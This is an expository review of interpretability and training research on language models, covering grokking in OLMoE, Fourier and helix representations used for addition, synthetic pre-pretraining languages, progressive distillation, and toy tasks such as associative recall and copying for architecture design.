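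They drew 10,000 texts from the model's pretraining data in each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalization, they briefly tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and scored it on a benchmark from the same domain, leaving out the 10% of test items the model was most likely to have seen in training.

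The researchers found no grokking across whole domains like that seen in modular arithmetic. Loss fell to a low level at many different times for different texts. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily once loss was low on enough texts, and mathematics and code required many more such texts than the other two domains.

However, low loss is a doubtful sign of memorization. In a robustness check on the chemistry texts, the loss threshold for memorization ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, so it could not recite the text. By contrast, a network that has memorized a division table gets nearly every training entry right.

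The model may not have been trained on the text yet, because at the first of the ten checkpoints about nine in ten of the sampled texts have not appeared in training.

Li and colleagues concede much of this. They attribute low loss on unseen text to the model interpolating or combining what it has already learned, and they note that earlier work might have called this generalization. So they are comparing two kinds of generalization, first to new text and later to benchmark questions. Song and Ye avoided the ambiguity in modular arithmetic by timing memorization on random answers, which no rule can predict. For a language model, researchers could compare the loss on texts it has read with the loss on similar texts held back from training, and count only the difference as memorization.

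### Does the grouping create the delay?

Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that grokking occurs locally, in matched groups of data. They grouped the texts by the checkpoint at which the model memorized them. They grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently, with an average accuracy above 80% from then on and at most one error. They then paired the groups of texts one to one with the groups of questions, matching them as closely in meaning as possible.

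In each of the four plotted pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumps some time after the loss on the texts levels off. The delay is longer for texts that the model memorized later.

The grouping causes the leap. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions, and the model permanently learns to answer 100 of them at each checkpoint from the second to the tenth. The overall score rises steadily, by about 11 percentage points per checkpoint. But if we group the questions by the checkpoint at which the model learned them, accuracy in every group jumps from 0% to 100%.

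Luck alone can produce such a jump. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 64 chance, on each question, of being wrong at the fifth checkpoint and right at the next five. Out of 10,000 questions, about 156 would seem to show sudden and lasting learning.

The grouping does not build in the delay in the same way, because the pairing depends on meaning, not time. If the texts and the questions had groups at the same checkpoints, and every group had one partner, the delays would average exactly zero, because pairs in which the questions came later would be balanced by pairs in which they came first.

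The choice of pairs can still make a delay more likely to appear. Li and colleagues concentrated on texts memorized early, because these leave more checkpoints to observe afterwards. If texts from the second checkpoint were paired at random with questions from one of the other nine checkpoints, the questions would come later in eight cases out of nine. Chance would not explain why the delay was longer for texts memorized later, since fewer checkpoints follow them. But four pairs are too few to establish that trend.

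The delay also depends on the loss threshold. A stricter threshold shortens the delay because texts count as memorized later. Li and colleagues varied the threshold only to check their measures of routing.

Even a real delay might mean only that solving algebra problems is harder than predicting text about algebra. This explanation doesn't apply to modular arithmetic, where the training equations and the unseen ones are equally hard. A better test on OLMoE would compare the observed delays with those from randomly shuffled pairs. It would also group the questions using one tuned copy of each checkpoint and measure accuracy with another, so that lucky answers from the first copy did not count toward the measured accuracy.

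### Routes through the experts

The study also found that the model changes internally while its loss on a text stays flat. Li and colleagues tracked which of the model's experts processed each text and defined two measures of the text's route through the layers.

The first is the distance between the routes of two texts. For each layer, they list the experts a text uses most until these account for 70% of the router's weight. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text's list into the other's. Suppose one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, while another uses 3 and 1 in the first layer and 9 and 4 in the second. Deleting expert 5 and replacing the last 1 with a 4 makes the routes identical, so the distance is 2.

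The second measure is how smoothly a single text's route runs from layer to layer. The router has a vector for each expert. Li and colleagues average these vectors within a layer, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, and compare the averages of neighbouring layers by the angle between them. (Their formula gives smoother routes lower values, but they report the results as if higher values meant smoother routes.)

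After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes of texts in the same domain became more alike, and each route became smoother. Similarity increased most in the early layers, while routes in the last layer became more varied. The distance between mathematics and code routes fluctuated without a trend, so the texts were not simply drifting towards the same experts.

Distance and smoothness both tracked benchmark scores closely. Across checkpoints, the correlation with accuracy was between $-0.93$ and $-0.98$ for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness, depending on the domain. For training loss, the correlation ranged from $-0.07$ to 0.79.

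These correlations are less informative than they look. Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints from before accuracy began to rise steadily, and their rank correlations imply that only four to six checkpoints remained in each domain. With so few checkpoints, anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy, including the number of training steps. To be useful for monitoring, a routing measure would have to be more informative than the number of steps, for example by predicting which of two models generalizes better after the same number of steps.

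They repeated the analysis on a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text. Routes again became more alike and smoother after the loss levelled off, and both measures correlated with accuracy on four commonsense benchmarks, with coefficients of at least 0.8 in absolute value. They tested this model without instruction tuning, so tuning can't have produced the result. The replication covers only the routing measures, not the delay between paired groups.

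They also prove that simpler routing leads to a better bound on generalization error, but only for a one-layer model with a fixed router. In OLMoE, the router keeps changing during training, so the proof cannot explain why routes become simpler or show that this improves benchmark scores.

If these measures hold up, one advantage over the progress measures for modular addition would be that researchers can compute them without knowing what solution the model is learning. But they require a mixture-of-experts model. Li and colleagues suggest looking for something similar in ordinary models, where every part of the network processes every token.

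### Grokking on repeated examples

Evidence of grokking is clearer when a model sees the same examples many times. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic reasoning tasks. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models generalized only after extended overfitting, as a structure for the task formed inside them. At first they fit a limited set of training examples but failed on others, which is the usual meaning of memorization. But these transformers did not have to learn a whole language at the same time.

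Huang and colleagues came closer to pretraining when they inserted modular addition into the training text of OLMo models and saw grokking. Some sums never appeared in training, so the researchers could distinguish memorizing from generalizing. A language model can therefore grok a small, closed task during pretraining if it sees enough examples. The OLMoE results do not establish that models acquire skills from ordinary text in this way.

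### Waves in a model that adds

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that language models use something like the rotation algorithm. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words, until it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly.

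They first read off the answer the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to estimate the size of the sum before producing the exact number.

Zhou and colleagues then examined how much each layer raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. For the sum $15+93=108$, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers. Another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and many layers gave higher scores to numbers near 108. If we plot the scores against the numbers from 0 to 520, these patterns form waves. A wave with period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and one with period 10 peaks at numbers with a particular last digit. Long waves raise the scores of a broad range of numbers. Adding up only the five strongest waves gave 108 the highest score.

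To test whether the model needs these waves, they removed either the long ones or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of its attention layers, its neuron layers, or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Most of the estimate of the answer's size therefore comes from the neuron layers, while the attention layers contribute more to getting the exact number. The errors fit this division. Without long waves in the neuron layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

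The model's embeddings of numbers already contained the waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, before it was fine-tuned on sums. The embeddings of several other pretrained models had similar waves. Zhou and colleagues also found them in the outputs of the later layers of GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four solved sums instead of fine-tuning.

When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random initial weights, it developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. Its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but it reached 100% with all five random seeds when the researchers gave it the embeddings from pretraining and kept them fixed. Pretraining on text thus supplied a representation of numbers that made addition much easier to learn.

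Resemblance to the real task may be a poor basis for choosing a toy task. Ordinary addition seems closer to what a language model has to do than addition modulo 113, but the networks trained only on it did not learn short waves, while those trained on modular addition did. The networks also differed in size and training, so the task may not be the only reason.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the whole rotation algorithm in three models without fine-tuning them. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was correct 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

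They propose that a model represents a number $a$ by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for each } T\right].$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a helix because, with a single circle, the numbers would wind around the line like the thread on a screw. It describes each number with nine values, whereas GPT-J's internal signal has 4,096.

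To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, such as $12+38$ in place of $47+38$. They then replaced the signal at that number with the helix for 47 and measured how much the score of 85 rose. Inserting the model's real signal for 47 raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, at the layer where it worked best. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions that capture the most variation in the signal raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09.

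Other checks support the helix. It still worked for numbers the researchers left out when fitting it, but not when they fitted it to numbers in shuffled order. Removing it from the signal damaged addition about as much as removing the whole signal. It captured less of what the model uses on other problems, and the nine general directions worked better for dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$.

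Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The neuron layers from 14 to 18 produce a helix for the answer, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for 84% of the effect of all the heads, and 11 of its 28 neuron layers account for 95% of the effect of all the neuron layers. With only 1% of the neurons active and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with combinations of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

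Kantamneni and Tegmark identified which layers turn the two helices into the helix of the answer, but not how those layers do it. They suspect that the layers use the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, as in the rotation algorithm, but they could not isolate that computation. In modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles but differ in how they combine them, so the evidence for a helix is stronger than the evidence for the Clock.

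### One sum worked both ways

The sum $47+38$ shows how far the toy algorithm applies to ordinary addition. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 47 lies at the same point as 7 (252°) and 38 at the same point as 8 (288°). These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the point for all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 47 lies at 169.2° and 38 at 136.8°. These angles add up to 306°, the point for 85.

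Suppose that the model scores each candidate $c$ by adding up $\cos\frac{2\pi(85-c)}{T}$ for the four periods. (Equal weights are a simplification.)

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

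So far this is the toy algorithm. It would be enough for addition modulo 100, where 85 and 185 are the same answer. But ordinary addition of two numbers below 100 can produce either sum. To tell them apart, the model needs the linear component of the helix or some other representation of size, which a network for modular addition doesn't need.

The periods also differ. In modular addition, each random seed produced its own small set of frequencies, whereas all three language models use periods that match decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every 10 numbers.

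The scores in the table also suggest that wrong answers will often be off by 10, because such an answer differs from the right one only on the longest circle and so scores nearly as high. When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their sums were multiples of 10, which fits the same explanation but does not show what happens inside those models.

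Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's errors come from failing to carry, and found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They trace the errors to the late layers that turn the helix into an answer. The rotation algorithm has no carrying step, because the circle with period 100 adds 47 and 38 without splitting them into digits. Carrying may therefore be a skill in the sense of a set of examples that require it, without being a separate step inside the model.

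GPT-J could in principle add using only the line, but it would have to represent numbers very precisely. A straight line fitted to its representations of numbers accounts for 99.7% of their variation, but adding positions along that line gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the model from small errors in its representations, though they call this evidence preliminary.

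### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue instead that similar models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single method. They studied Llama3-8B in most detail and report similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To find the arithmetic circuit and test its parts, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

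In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the neuron layers kept 96% of the model's performance when everything else was fixed at its average value. Performance was measured by the score of the right answer relative to the highest score. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep performance high.

Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For $226-68$, it therefore raises the score of 158, along with the scores of 30 wrong answers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

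Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. This share depends partly on how generous the matching is, since a neuron counts as following a rule if 60% of the prompts agree, and there are many rules it could match. Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It fell less on other prompts. The model also failed far more often when they switched off neurons whose rules all applied to a given prompt than when they switched off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

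The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 follows a simple rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 10. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 indicates the answer's approximate size, which is the role of long-period waves in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) similarly describes parallel paths in an Anthropic model, one for the approximate size of a sum and one for its last digit.

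Researchers still disagree about whether the model first assembles a single representation of the answer, which later neurons then use. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole signal at the last token with a helix for $a+b$, described by nine values. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than 27 general directions did. That would be surprising if the neurons computed their contributions independently, using the two original numbers.

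The helix for the answer worked less well in Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses additional or modified methods, perhaps because its neuron layers are more complicated. They traced the computation in GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama3-8B, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Both studies cover only numbers that the model reads as a single token. A model that splits 47 into a 4 and a 7 also needs a way to combine the digits.

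### How the arithmetic develops

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, checking every 10,000 steps. Neurons took on their final rules gradually. At earlier checkpoints, an average of 79% of the rule-following neurons' total contribution came from those that already followed their final rule. At every checkpoint, accuracy on a prompt fell close to zero when the researchers switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to it. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced.

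By contrast, in a network that groks modular addition, the rotation algorithm replaces memorized answers. Pythia-6.9B is also one of the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, so it seems to share part of a mechanism with the toy networks without showing their delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing. This is plausible because numbers appear in many kinds of training text, and representing their last digits is useful for more than addition.

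This analysis began at step 23,000 of 143,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good accuracy on arithmetic. The results therefore rule out a late switch from one method to another but do not show how the ability first arose. Fitting the helix to earlier checkpoints, saved at short intervals, would show whether the helix forms before accuracy rises, as the circuit for modular addition does.

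## Toy tasks put to use: training data, architecture tests and diagnosis

Toy tasks can be useful for building language models even if small networks learn differently from large ones. Developers can train a model on artificial strings before training it on text, or choose between designs by their scores on toy tasks. They can also reproduce a large model's failure in a network small enough to analyze in detail. Developers can then use natural text to check whether the toy task helped.

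### Brackets before English

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared four artificial languages for pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on synthetic data before the model trains on text.

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Every bracket closes |
| Nested brackets | ([{}]) | The last bracket to open closes first |
| Crossing brackets | ([{])} | Every bracket closes, in any order |
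| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

Some English dependencies nest like brackets. In "the dog that the cats chase runs", "dog" takes the singular verb "runs", which comes only after the inner clause ends.

The researchers trained copies of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on these languages, then trained each copy on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets helped most. A copy that spent its first 500 steps (about 30 million tokens) on them reached a lower loss on web text than one that spent those steps on additional web text. Nested brackets also helped more than additional text, but worked best at about 1,000 steps. Beyond some point, more training on brackets made the later model worse. The copying language did not lower the loss at any length of training.

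Hu and colleagues had predicted that the best language would have hierarchical structure and that transformers could learn it well enough to handle longer strings than those in training. Crossing brackets fit this description because a network only has to count the open brackets of each kind, whereas with nested brackets it also has to track the order in which they opened. The results agree with the prediction, but the test covered only four languages, which differ in several ways.

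The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Pre-pretraining on random strings led to a worse later loss than no pre-pretraining, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. The researchers also generated strings that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in the crossing brackets but did not follow the rule. These worked less well than real brackets, although matching triples worked better than matching pairs, which worked better than matching single tokens.

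To see whether the model reused what it had learned, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting crossing brackets. After the model had been trained on web text, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. The model did better with the bracket heads than with a random half or the other half, though not as well as with all its heads. It had therefore come to rely on the bracket heads for English. These heads may not still do the same computation, since a head can stay important while its function changes.

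In a larger experiment, a model with a billion parameters trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When it trained on crossing brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. The researchers estimated that each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of text. But the model trained on only about 1.6 tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb is 20, and developers often go well beyond it, so the experiment covers only the beginning of an ordinary pretraining run.

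Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, set a harder test by keeping most of the network fixed after the bracket training. They used an 8-million-parameter model and three bracket languages: nested brackets, crossing brackets, and a variant of crossing brackets in which each stretch of 16 tokens uses only eight kinds of bracket. They then trained parts of the model on simple English stories. The table shows the loss in nats.

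| First phase | Only embeddings adjusted | Last transformer layer adjusted too |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Crossing brackets | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Variant with eight kinds at a time | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The same model reached a loss of 1.2 when it trained on English from scratch. When choosing between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, it gave the right word about 1.6 times the probability of the wrong one on average, compared with about 1.3 times for the best bracket model. What a network learns from brackets is therefore not nearly enough for English, though some artificial languages prepare it better than others. The brackets' contribution is harder to determine, because adjustable embeddings can learn a good deal about word frequencies on their own. A fixed network with random weights would be a useful comparison.

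### Faster learning in a similar order

*Logic Before Language* measures whether artificial data changes the order in which a model learns its skills, which neither of these studies did, and it follows training for much longer. Its artificial data consists of formal derivations that use 247 rules of inference, such as the rule that "P or Q" and "not P" together give Q. The network receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and has to produce the next step. Every derivation appears in several versions with different symbols, which makes it harder for the network to rely on surface patterns.

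A model with 254 million parameters was trained first on about 2.6 billion tokens of derivations and then on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, other copies started with brackets or with procedures such as sorting a list, or had no artificial data. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 11 equally likely tokens.

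| First phase | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks | Correlation of learning order with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 0.80 |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% | 0.77 |
| Logic | 11.074 | 87.4% | 0.80 |

All three kinds of artificial data lowered perplexity by about 1%, so the large advantage of logic appears only on the tasks, which come from the collection that Liu, Sun and colleagues used to study learning order. The model that began with logic reached an average score of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without artificial data. But the model without artificial data finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% and then fallen back. When a model first crosses a threshold can evidently depend on fluctuations.

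The accuracy figures are also less precise than they look. Eight of the 17 tasks have 20 questions or fewer, and one has a single question. If all tasks count equally, the answer to that one question moves the average by almost 6 points, more than half the difference between training with logic and training with no artificial data. The researchers chose the 17 tasks after training, keeping those on which at least one configuration had reached 80%, and they trained each configuration fully with only one seed. The comparison may also underestimate brackets, because that model trained on 2.6 billion tokens of them, more than 80 times the amount that worked best for Hu and colleagues, who found that too much does harm.

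The order in which the model learned the tasks changed little. The correlation of 0.80 is close to the average of 0.81 that Liu, Sun and colleagues found between models, although tasks that neither model learned may have inflated their figure. The 0.80 seems to avoid this problem, because the number of tasks varies between pairs of models, as it would if each comparison included only tasks that both had learned. But with only 14 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.93. Comparing two models trained without artificial data from different seeds would show how much the order varies by chance. For now, the evidence suggests that pre-pretraining speeds up the learning of skills more than it changes their order.

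### Shared structure, different learning

The second phase of training starts from the weights at the end of the first, so how suddenly the network reached them makes no difference. A benefit that remains under good controls is therefore evidence that brackets and English share some useful structure, but it is no reason to expect language learning to show the toy task's breakthroughs or plateaus.

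A toy task can resemble something language models do and still be poor training data. Language models rely on copying, but pre-pretraining on the copying language did not lower the loss.

### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Distillation provides the closest link between a toy task's learning dynamics and a training method. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". A better teacher does not always produce a better student, but developers had found a remedy that works: letting the student imitate a series of the teacher's checkpoints instead of only the last one. *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this remedy.

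They used sparse parity to find out why. A teacher that has mastered a parity gives only the right answer, so its student has to search for the relevant bits just as a network trained on labels does. A teacher in the middle of its breakthrough is more informative, because its output still correlates slightly with each relevant bit on its own.

Suppose this output has a correlation of 0.1 with each relevant bit and none with the others. With 1,000 examples, the random error in each measured correlation is only about 0.03, so the relevant bits stand out. The student can then find them one at a time instead of searching through whole sets. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that such a student needs fewer examples, and confirmed the speed-up in experiments.

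They then looked for a similar curriculum in transformers trained on synthetic grammars and on Wikipedia and books, and found that successive checkpoints of the teacher used longer and longer context. An early checkpoint can therefore teach the student short-range patterns before a later one introduces long-range ones.

The method is useful in all three settings, but the explanation fits parity best. In language, even a fully trained teacher's output contains more than the right answer. After "The capital of Peru is", the teacher may give a little probability to other Peruvian cities and almost none to "Tuesday", and the student can learn some geography from the difference. Early checkpoints may still help, but the student does not depend on them for partial information the way it does in parity.

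### A recall test that missed the problem

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The gated convolution, an alternative that needs less computation, mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend on their distance but not their content, then multiplies the result by a signal computed from the input. Developers of such designs often tested them on associative recall, a toy task that gated convolutions solved perfectly. The network reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, followed by one of the letters, and has to give the matching number.

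On natural text, models with gated convolutions did less well than models with attention. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that perplexity was up to 2.1 points higher with gated convolutions. To find the cause, they picked out tokens that complete a pair already present in the passage but rare in the training data. If "Tim Rice" appears twice in a passage, for example, the second "Rice" is such a token. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

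At about 150 million parameters, Hyena, one of the convolutional designs, had a loss of 1.61 on these tokens, compared with 0.77 for attention. The tokens are only 6.4% of the total, but the difference of 0.84 adds 0.054 to the average loss, which is about the whole difference between the two models. Even an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

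The toy task had not revealed a failure of the skill it was meant to test. It required only one match per sequence, always at the same position, and used fewer than 50 symbols. In a real passage, a model has to recall many things at varying distances, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues added these features in a new version, multi-query associative recall, and the gap appeared there too. They also proved that gated convolutions must get wider as the sequence gets longer, whereas attention does not.

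This analysis suggested adding attention only at repeated pairs of tokens, which closed 97.4% of the gap on natural text. A toy task can therefore point to the right design change, but here researchers first had to examine natural text to learn what the task should contain.

Transformers with full attention get perfect scores on the new task, so *Rodimus* (2024) uses it only to compare recurrent models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. Researchers still use the task to test new designs of this kind. *Memory by Design* (2026), for instance, tests small two-layer models on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens with 256 pairs to remember. A high score shows that a design can store and find many items, which is necessary for recall in text, but it is little evidence that the design can learn the other things a language model must.

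### From toy scores to language-model loss

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to test a wider range of abilities with six toy tasks. Three are versions of recall, including one with irrelevant tokens mixed in and one with keys and values that span several tokens. The others involve copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorization. Each takes only minutes of training. A recurrent model could do better at recall just by having a larger memory, so the researchers compared designs with equal memory size.

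Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs with higher toy scores tended to have lower perplexity for the same amount of computation, especially among designs of the same type. They illustrate the correlation at a budget of $2\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 400 million parameters, so the correlation at that budget is not direct evidence about much larger models.

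A correlation among known designs could partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. More impressively, Poli and colleagues also used the scores to find new hybrid designs, which combine different types of layer. These achieved up to 20% lower perplexity than strong existing designs with the same amount of computation.

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu gives a different reason to use toy tests. He argues that when models have 1.3 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens, a scale that university researchers can afford, chance often hides the differences between designs, whereas toy tasks can show them clearly. Toy tests of reasoning and knowledge led him to "Canon layers", which add a weighted sum of the signals from neighbouring tokens to each token's signal. Olsson and colleagues used a similar change to make induction possible in a single layer.

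Canon layers improved several types of network on the toy tasks, and Allen-Zhu reports gains in ordinary pretraining at the scale just mentioned. But if pretraining at this scale is too noisy to rank designs reliably, it can confirm only large effects, and not most of a ranking based on toy tasks.

### Rankings that held and rankings that did not

Toy tests had earlier disappointed researchers who study how to combine known parts in new ways. In SCAN, an artificial task from 2018, a network turns commands into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one test, the training data include "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs, and the network must then translate "jump twice". Ordinary networks of the time failed badly, and researchers designed specialized ones that succeeded.

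Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tested whether such methods could also translate questions written by people into formal queries. They split the data so that the test required new combinations, and the methods that solved SCAN did not carry over. In SCAN's tiny vocabulary, each word always contributes to the meaning in the same way, and a method can be built around that regularity, but people ask for the same thing in many different ways. The researchers got better results by combining a grammar-based method with a pretrained language model that took over where the grammar failed.

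However, synthetic tests do not have to look like language to rank methods correctly. In *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?* (2021), Liu, Lee and colleagues compared how 20 question-answering methods ranked on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with how they ranked on 32 other benchmarks. Some small synthetic benchmarks that the researchers had carefully constructed ranked the methods much as SQuAD did, although their text did not resemble natural language.

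The two results are compatible. SCAN isolates one difficulty and omits another that matters just as much in practice, while Liu, Lee and colleagues tried to include whatever separates good methods from bad ones on SQuAD. They could do this because they already knew how the methods had performed. Their study shows that a synthetic test can rank methods correctly, but a developer with a new method needs to recognize such a test before knowing how the method performs on real data. Arora and colleagues had similar prior knowledge when they redesigned the recall task. The new hybrids of Poli and colleagues are a better check of whether toy tasks predict performance, because the toy scores came first.

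### Why language models make copying errors

Researchers can also start from a fault in large models and use toy tasks to look for its cause. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, to reproduce strings of two symbols, or to turn a list of measurements into a Python list. The strings were far shorter than the models' length limits. All the models made errors on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones.

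Repetition made copying harder. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols to make a string of 1,000, then flipped some at random. When they flipped fewer symbols, the string stayed more repetitive and the models copied it correctly less often.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models mix two methods. One finds each symbol by its position in the input. The other works like an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and copies what came next. In the string 011010, for example, 01 is followed once by 1 and once by 0, so matching only the last two symbols doesn't determine what a model should write after 01.

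Longer matches solve this problem for random strings but not for repetitive ones. In 100 random bits, a stretch of 15 is usually unique. If a block of 10 symbols repeats 100 times without errors, a stretch of 15 occurs in almost every repetition. Matching causes no errors while the block keeps repeating, but it can lose the exact place in the string and so miss a flipped symbol or stop at the wrong point.

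To test this account, the researchers trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 100 bits. Networks trained on uniformly random bits copied such strings perfectly but did badly on more repetitive strings, as expected if they relied on matching. When the training data included strings made mostly of one symbol, the networks copied all the types of string almost perfectly, but only up to the lengths they had trained on. In a small network the researchers examined, some attention went to the markers around the input, which could help it track position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head.

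Finding the right position is hard because the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. Standard position encodings represent the distance between two tokens, and Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with such an encoding can copy every binary string of up to five bits. Two layers are enough in principle, so deeper networks seem to fail because training doesn't find a solution they could represent.

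Their remedy gives each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each copied symbol is a fixed number of columns from its source, regardless of the string's length. A one-layer network with this encoding copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in its training data.

They then pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the largest models' accuracy on the type of string used in fine-tuning.

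| Length | Standard encoding | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions, and a comparison at 730 million parameters showed nearly equal loss on text. The new encoding improved copying without obviously hurting performance elsewhere. It relies on line breaks, though, and a version that learns where rows should begin has been tested less.

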